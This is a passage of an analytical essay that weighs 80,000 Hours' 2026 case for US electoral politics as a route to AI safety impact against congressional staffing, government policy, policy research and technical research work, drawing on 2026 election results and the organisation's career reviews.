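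80,000 Hours can give little help with that decision, because charity law prevents it from recommending particular candidates or parties. It can advise people on whether politics would suit them and direct them to other resources. The version it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum listed job boards for each party and included two tactical guides that other people had recommended, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. In a forum discussion, *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, a reader had asked why 80,000 Hours had no article on how to build a campaign in a contested congressional primary. Someone replied that existing programmes, such as Run for Something on the Democratic side, already train candidates. The 2026 review doesn't explain how to campaign in that detail either.

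80,000 Hours tells readers that party control can decide AI policy, but because of the legal limit it doesn't tell them which party would handle AI better. Readers who choose the wrong party could work hard and make things worse.

### Do the two sides cancel out?

If one campaign hires better staff or raises more money, its opponent may respond by doing the same, so the extra effort achieves nothing. 80,000 Hours accepts that this objection may be partly true in theory, but gives three replies. The first is that campaigns don't compete efficiently, because talent and good ideas are scarce and an opponent can't always match them. This is convincing for unusual skills, but less so for money, which donors on the other side can quickly supply.

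It also replies that many elections are barely contested and that skilled staff and funding are scarce. This is probably true of small races. But the leverage argument depends on the few close races that decide control of Congress, where both parties concentrate their staff and money.

The last reply is that thoughtful people entering politics across the spectrum could make the system healthier whoever wins. That would be a gain, but it requires people to join both parties. If 80,000 Hours' readers lean left as heavily as the wider effective altruism movement does, most of those who enter politics will join the same party.

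The 2026 elections partly test the claims about money and primaries. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. A group funded by investors in OpenAI spent millions against him, and groups partly funded by its rival Anthropic then spent even more on his behalf (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The zero-sum objection predicts this kind of reaction. City & State (2026), citing Politico, put the totals at roughly $8 million against Bores and $18 million for him. He still lost to Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39% with 85% of the vote counted (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*). In November, Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco against Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed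 (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Both finalists were Democrats, because California sends the top two candidates to the general election whatever their party, so the primary alone didn't settle this safe seat. Elsewhere, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). These results are only weak evidence for 80,000 Hours' view that money matters less than people assume, since 2026 was a good year for Democrats and Lasher had strong local support.

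### Can a newcomer win, and govern better?

80,000 Hours argues that an enterprising first-time candidate has a good chance of winning because many offices attract little competition. It cites six candidates for California's State Assembly who had no opponent in the 2024 primary, one of whom had none in the general election either. The Assembly has 80 seats, so by that count more than nine in ten primaries were contested. An uncontested seat may also be hard to win. Incumbents often run unopposed because they are popular, or because the other party has no hope of winning the district. 80,000 Hours responds that some incumbents are weak and have never faced a strong opponent. That may be true, but local rivals have usually considered the same seat and decided not to run.

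Incumbents do sometimes lose. In June 2026 Darializa Avila Chevalier, a 32-year-old organiser, narrowly beat a five-term member of the House in a New York primary, NPR reported. But the city's popular new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had endorsed her. Bores and Wiener were both already state legislators. A newcomer can avoid facing an incumbent by waiting for an open seat, but the wait may be long. Wiener ran for San Francisco's first open House seat in nearly four decades, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

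*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a forum post about Flynn's defeat, is even more optimistic. It includes a guess that over 30% of American effective altruists would have a better than 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to their local community and practised communicating. By that estimate, if 1,000 such people tried, at least 200 would get in. That is hard to believe, since it would be more than a third of Congress. The post also argues that political experience and a good track record are very valuable even when super PACs support the candidate. This argument fits the 2026 results better than the guess does, and it supports starting with a state legislature, which 80,000 Hours describes as a springboard to higher office.

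80,000 Hours expects its readers to govern better than the people they would replace because it thinks its readers want to solve the world's most pressing problems and know more than most people about risks from AI and engineered pandemics. It admits that people with other priorities may disagree. Technical knowledge is scarce in Congress, where fewer than 10% of recent House members had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

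But people who know about AI may not know how to pass a law. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* points out that nobody in the forum's discussion of Flynn seemed to know why Democrats, who held the House, hadn't passed their own president's pandemic plan. Readers who won office would also face the same pressures as the politicians they replaced. 80,000 Hours makes its claim conditional on learning to govern well, but that is a demanding condition.

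A candidate who supports AI safety might replace someone who also supports it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Lasher had co-sponsored AI safety legislation too, so electing Bores in his place would have changed less on AI than Bores's record suggests. A candidate who cares about AI safety makes the most difference where the likely winner would ignore or oppose it, but voters in those races may be the hardest to persuade.

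### What one campaign worker adds

80,000 Hours points to elections with tiny margins to show that campaign work matters. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the presidency. In 2017, the race in one Virginia district ended in a tie, and a random draw settled both the seat and control of the state's lower house. A slightly better campaign could have changed either result. But thousands of people worked on the Florida campaigns, and nobody could have known beforehand that the margin would be so small.

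A worker's expected effect depends on how many votes they add and how likely the race is to be that close. Suppose the margin in a House race could be anything up to 10,000 votes either way, with every result equally likely, and a good organiser adds 200 votes. The organiser changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by fewer than 200 votes, a chance of 200 in 20,000, or 1 in 100. If the seat then has a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the majority, the chance of changing control of the House is 1 in 5,000. The Florida example makes the odds look far better than they are, though they could still justify a year's work, given how much the majority controls.

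The same problem came up in a forum discussion called *Politics is an EA blindspot*. One participant estimated that a Kamala Harris victory in 2024 would have sent about $16 billion more to international aid over a presidential term. Another asked whether there was any reason to think extra effort could have affected the result. The expected benefit of campaign work depends on that as well as on the stakes. A worker who raised Harris's chance of winning by one in a million would have added $16,000 of aid in expectation, while one who raised it by one in 10,000 would have added $1.6 million. 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate where a typical campaign worker falls in that range.

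80,000 Hours cites evidence that stronger campaigns, such as those with more funding, tend to win more voters. But donors prefer likely winners, so well-funded candidates would tend to do better even if the money had no effect. 80,000 Hours also partly credits an effective opposing campaign for the 2017 defeat of Roy Moore, a Republican Senate candidate in heavily Republican Alabama. But incriminating information about Moore's past came out during the race, and it probably hurt him more than his opponent's campaign did.

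80,000 Hours' other story is about Harris, who dropped out of the 2020 Democratic primary before voting began. It says most observers blamed her strategy and staff, and suggests she could have done better because her 2024 campaign was competitive. But in 2024 she became the nominee without winning a contested primary, and almost any major-party nominee would have been competitive that year.

The claim about small races is more persuasive. Parties, interest groups and the media put most of their effort into prominent elections, so in a local race more depends on the campaign itself. 80,000 Hours compares these campaigns to startups, in that they have more work than people to do it and a capable beginner can quickly take charge of something nobody else is covering. Someone who does well can move to a larger race in the next cycle or follow a winning candidate into government. A single worker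 probably has the best chance of changing the result in a small race, although the winners have less power over AI than members of Congress do.

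## Elected office compared with staff, policy and technical work

80,000 Hours doesn't rank electoral politics against policy or technical work. It advises readers to choose by personal fit among the 24 careers in its spring 2026 list, *Top career paths*. It labels six of them "Key bottleneck". The six are US electoral politics, AI safety fieldbuilding (getting more people to work on AI safety), grantmaking, pandemic prevention, scaling organisations, and technical governance (applying technical expertise to policy). AI safety technical research, congressional staffing and AI policy in the US government are on the list without the label.

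A year earlier, in 2025, 80,000 Hours ranked its top paths by expected impact, assuming equal personal fit. AI governance came first and technical safety research second. US electoral politics didn't appear. The closest match was the old review of British party politics, which was listed among reviews that 80,000 Hours said were a little out of date.

80,000 Hours doesn't define the "Key bottleneck" label on the list, but it probably means that a shortage of people in the field is holding up progress. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* makes that kind of case for fieldbuilding: some of the most promising jobs are hard to fill because many qualified people prefer to do research or policy work themselves. If that is what the label means, it doesn't put politics above technical research, because a more important field can have less need for additional people.

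80,000 Hours rates electoral politics, congressional staffing, AI policy in the US government and technical research all as "Recommended", each after a "medium-depth investigation", so the ratings don't rank one above another. According to its reviews, the paths differ in how soon the work can have an effect, what the obstacles are and how closely the work ties a person to a party.

| Path | Time before the work can matter | Main obstacle | Party ties |
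|---|---|---|---|
| Running for office | Years, for most new legislators | Most campaigns lose | Nearly always |
| Campaign work | Months | Finding a candidate who will act on AI | Lasting |
| Congressional staff | One to two years to reach legislative work from entry level | Many jobs are never advertised | Nearly always |
| Federal agencies | Long for junior civil servants | Senior posts are scarce | Strong for political appointees |
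| Policy research | Often long | Much of the research may prove useless | Depends on the employer |
| Technical research | Under a year to several years of preparation | Strong competition for jobs | Not discussed |

### How congressional staff shape laws

Congressional staff fall into three groups. Personal staff work for one senator or representative and deal with everything from voters' letters to policy. Committee staff specialise in their committee's subject and do most of the drafting and negotiating of bills. Leadership staff work for leaders such as the Speaker of the House. 80,000 Hours thinks legislative jobs with committees and leaders offer the most influence, although it says it knows little about what leadership staff do.

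Staff suggest ideas for bills, write the text and advise members how to vote. They also help choose expert witnesses for hearings and write the questions. Ted Kennedy, who served in the Senate for almost 47 years, estimated that staff do 95% of the "nitty-gritty" work on bills.

Julie Chon's career shows how this can work. She spent six years in finance, then volunteered for John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign, where two speechwriters helped her find a job with a Democratic campaign committee. After Democrats won the Senate in 2006, its Banking Committee hired her. When the committee was writing new financial rules after the 2008 crash, she brought in two outsiders, including Steve Eisman, a hedge fund manager who had bet against the housing market. They argued for regulating derivatives, the contracts that had helped bring down the insurer AIG. The committee's first draft, finished soon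 afterwards, had a strong section on derivatives, and similar rules became part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. But Chon says an international consensus for tougher rules was already forming, so Congress might have acted without her.

Government employees told 80,000 Hours of several occasions when one staffer on an appropriations committee, which sets agencies' funding, raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior official thought that an extra $100 million for great government programmes was worth about as much as $50 million for similarly promising work outside government. 80,000 Hours concluded that a staffer on the right committee might do as much good as someone who moved tens of millions of dollars to the best programmes in their field. It guessed that this was more than a foundation's programme officer could influence (up to $10–20 million a year) or the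 most successful quantitative traders could earn (about $10 million a year).

The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the $100 million is the size of a single change, while the other two figures are annual. A staffer who achieved one such increase in ten years would move the equivalent of $5 million a year at the official's conversion rate. The examples are also the ones people remembered, and 80,000 Hours named only four interviewees for the whole review: a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees, one of whom had been a staffer.

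Academic evidence on staff was scarce. Sara Hagedorn's 2015 dissertation at the University of Colorado found that even the most junior staff bring ideas to members. 80,000 Hours pointed out that Hagedorn had interviewed only personal staff, who may overrate their own importance, and had counted any influence on any policy, however minor.

It therefore turned to studies of lobbyists who used to work in government. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found that when two sides fought over a policy, the side with more of these lobbyists won 63% of the time. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that when a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue. 80,000 Hours reasoned that if an old relationship with a senator is worth so much, people who still work for one must have at least as much influence.

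This evidence is suggestive, but clients may pay for meetings that change nothing, and a side that can afford more former officials may win for other reasons. The revenue study is more useful to someone choosing an employer. Revenue losses were large for lobbyists tied to members of the powerful Senate Finance, Senate Appropriations and House Ways and Means committees. Lobbyists whose former bosses sat on none of these had no measurable loss. A staffer's influence probably also depends a great deal on which committees their boss sits on.

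80,000 Hours warned that staff lose their jobs if their boss loses an election and have fewer opportunities when their party is in the minority. Many work 12-hour days. Staff also have to develop policies they think are bad. Newcomers may have to start as unpaid interns because offices tend to hire people they already know. For the long term, 80,000 Hours recommended aiming for the executive branch, which seemed to have more high-impact senior posts. It saw Congress as a good place to start for someone with only a bachelor's degree, since agencies value people who know how to get things done in Congress.

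Much of this advice is old. The review is undated, but 80,000 Hours probably first published it between late 2016 and January 2019, because it cites a White House report on AI from October 2016 and its page has a lower post number than the January 2019 article on US AI policy. 80,000 Hours has since edited it to mention a Pentagon AI office that dates from 2022. But the pay figures are from 2013, and the review still recommends the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a route into federal agencies that President Trump ended in 2025. The way staff and members work together has probably changed less than the pay or the entry routes.

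### Does the bottleneck lie in elections or in carrying out policy?

80,000 Hours most likely published its newer review, *AI policy in the US government*, in June 2026. It still listed the review as "Coming soon" on its spring list, and the review was online by mid-June.

The review's case for government work differs from its case for running for office. Research groups and advocates produce many ideas, but someone in government has to turn them into laws or enforceable rules. 80,000 Hours thinks this step is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with the ideas. It includes getting the details right, handling disputes between agencies and writing language that holds up. 80,000 Hours also thinks that even fairly junior people can make a big difference.

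Its example is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they mostly dealt with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the rise in deaths, which continued through 2022. The example shows that a popular law can miss the main cause of a problem. It is weaker evidence about implementation, because officials could have carried out the prescription rules perfectly without stopping the fentanyl. It best supports the need for people in government who notice when a threat has changed, which may be even more important for AI.

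In a note to its electoral politics review, 80,000 Hours argues that whoever influences elections also influences the range of things officials can do. Career officials serve political appointees, who serve elected leaders. Legislators write the laws, control the budgets and confirm the appointments.

Both arguments can be right, because a good outcome needs both willing politicians and workable rules, and which is scarcer changes over time. If most members of Congress oppose any AI safety law, a skilled drafter can do little beyond limiting the damage, and the next election matters more. If most want a law but have only a vague idea of what it should require, a good drafter adds much more than another sympathetic member would. Public support for more regulation suggests that Congress is more likely to want a law, though it doesn't guarantee a majority for any particular bill.

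### Party labels and the risk of doing harm

Jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, and political appointments in the executive branch almost always go to people affiliated with the president's party. 80,000 Hours warns that even a donation can tie someone to one party. Civil servants stay on when the presidency changes hands, though 80,000 Hours still generally advises against starting in a junior civil service job.

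The same review recommends campaign work as a way into a congressional office, "especially with the midterms coming up". This is good advice for people who already know which party they want to work with, but for anyone else it conflicts with the warning about party ties. Democrats won the midterms and will choose the committee chairs from January 2027. Working for the majority is usually more influential, so Democratic staff will have the better openings for the next two years. Republican staff can still build experience for a later majority.

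80,000 Hours sees a higher risk of accidental harm in government than on most other governance paths, partly because mistakes are hard to undo. A think tank can correct a misguided report much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Officials could politicise AI safety, give the impression that they are managing the risks when they aren't, or block very beneficial technology. In a later review of national security careers, 80,000 Hours adds that people in these jobs may lend legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI.

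Candidates and campaign staff probably run the greatest risk of politicising AI safety, because their job is to persuade voters to choose one side. Committee staffers also work for a party, but largely out of public view, and they often have to negotiate with the other party's staff. Committee work is therefore the safer choice for someone mainly worried about AI safety becoming a partisan cause.

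### Research inside and outside AI companies

Policy researchers can influence government without joining it. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers began working on AI in 2019, when few policymakers were interested. They studied export controls, data protection and cybersecurity. When the government later needed expertise, they testified to Congress on hardware export controls, and the centre's founding director became an adviser to the president.

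The example 80,000 Hours chose is a success, but it also passes on a warning from several experts that much AI governance research may prove useless. Even when a government adopts a policy, researchers can seldom tell whether their work made the difference or whether the policy did any good. Campaign workers find out whether their candidate won, though they also rarely know whether their work caused the win. Research experience is the most important qualification for research jobs. Political skill is critical mainly in government roles that deal with elected officials and their staff.

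Technical researchers work directly on making AI systems safe. Some experiment on existing models, for instance by testing them for dangerous abilities or studying how they reach their answers. Others use mathematics to work out what properties a safe system would need. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says this work "may just be the highest-impact thing you can do" for someone who is a good fit. 80,000 Hours first published that review in June 2023, almost three years before its review recommending US electoral politics, so it can't have based that statement on a comparison of the two.

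80,000 Hours' case for technical research rested partly on how few people did it. The organization put the number at about 300 in 2022. The jobs were still hard to get because the field was short of managers to supervise newcomers. Researchers also disagree sharply about which approaches help, and some believe that others' work increases the danger. 80,000 Hours notes that technical researchers may be able to move into governance, where few people have technical training or industry experience, but it describes no similar route from campaigns into technical research.

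### What short timelines change

80,000 Hours released the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice for the strangest time in history* in May 2026. It reported in the episode summary that some leading AI researchers saw a 10% chance of AI systems beginning to automate AI research in 2026, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If they are right, time to influence where AI leads could be running out. Todd has written a new book about choosing a career in these conditions.

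Those forecasts count against a first run for Congress, because a newcomer who won in 2028 would probably take office after AI had begun automating AI research. Congress would still have important decisions to make, but the newcomer would have little say in them. An experienced engineer may start safety research as quickly as a new campaign worker can become useful. An expert who joins a committee's staff directly can skip the year or two that most graduates spend on administrative work and letters from voters. Someone who expects AI to advance more slowly has more reason to consider elected office, because they would have time to build influence.

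### A machine-learning engineer chooses a path

Suppose a machine-learning engineer is a US citizen, likes meeting people and wants to reduce the risks from AI. 80,000 Hours generally advises people to consider both a path's potential and their personal fit for it.

Fit for technical research is the easiest to test. 80,000 Hours says a strong software engineer could apply straight away for jobs running experiments. It also cites a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which was interested in interviewing engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. That test dates from before AI could do much of the coding, so passing it is now weaker evidence of ability, and an engineer would learn more from applying for a few jobs.

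Congress is also promising because few people with strong technical backgrounds look for work there, which gives this engineer an advantage with the committees that handle AI. The AAAS Science and Technology Policy Fellowship places scientists and engineers with members or committees for a year, on a stipend that the staffing review puts at $75,000 to $100,000. The fellowship requires a science PhD, or a master's degree in engineering plus work experience. Liking people helps, but 80,000 Hours says staff also have to build trust quickly, work out what others need and put up with a very slow process. The engineer could find out whether the work would suit them by having 20 to 30 informal conversations, which 80,000 Hours considers normal for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington.

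As a candidate, the engineer would offer technical knowledge that few legislators have, but would have to ask strangers for money, take positions on subjects unrelated to AI and accept a good chance of losing. Volunteering on a local campaign for a few weeks would show whether the engineer could tolerate these demands. But it could associate the engineer with a party, so the conversations in Washington should come first.

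On these criteria, the engineer should probably start with technical governance, which needs both technical knowledge and an interest in policy, and which 80,000 Hours also labels a key bottleneck. This work includes developing tests for dangerous abilities in AI models and setting security standards for AI companies. A congressional fellowship would be a good alternative. Either would leave the engineer better prepared to run for office, and the first filing deadlines for the 2028 congressional primaries are still about a year away. If the engineer already has a strong local reputation and a winnable seat is about to open, running should come first, because a chance like that may not come again for decades.
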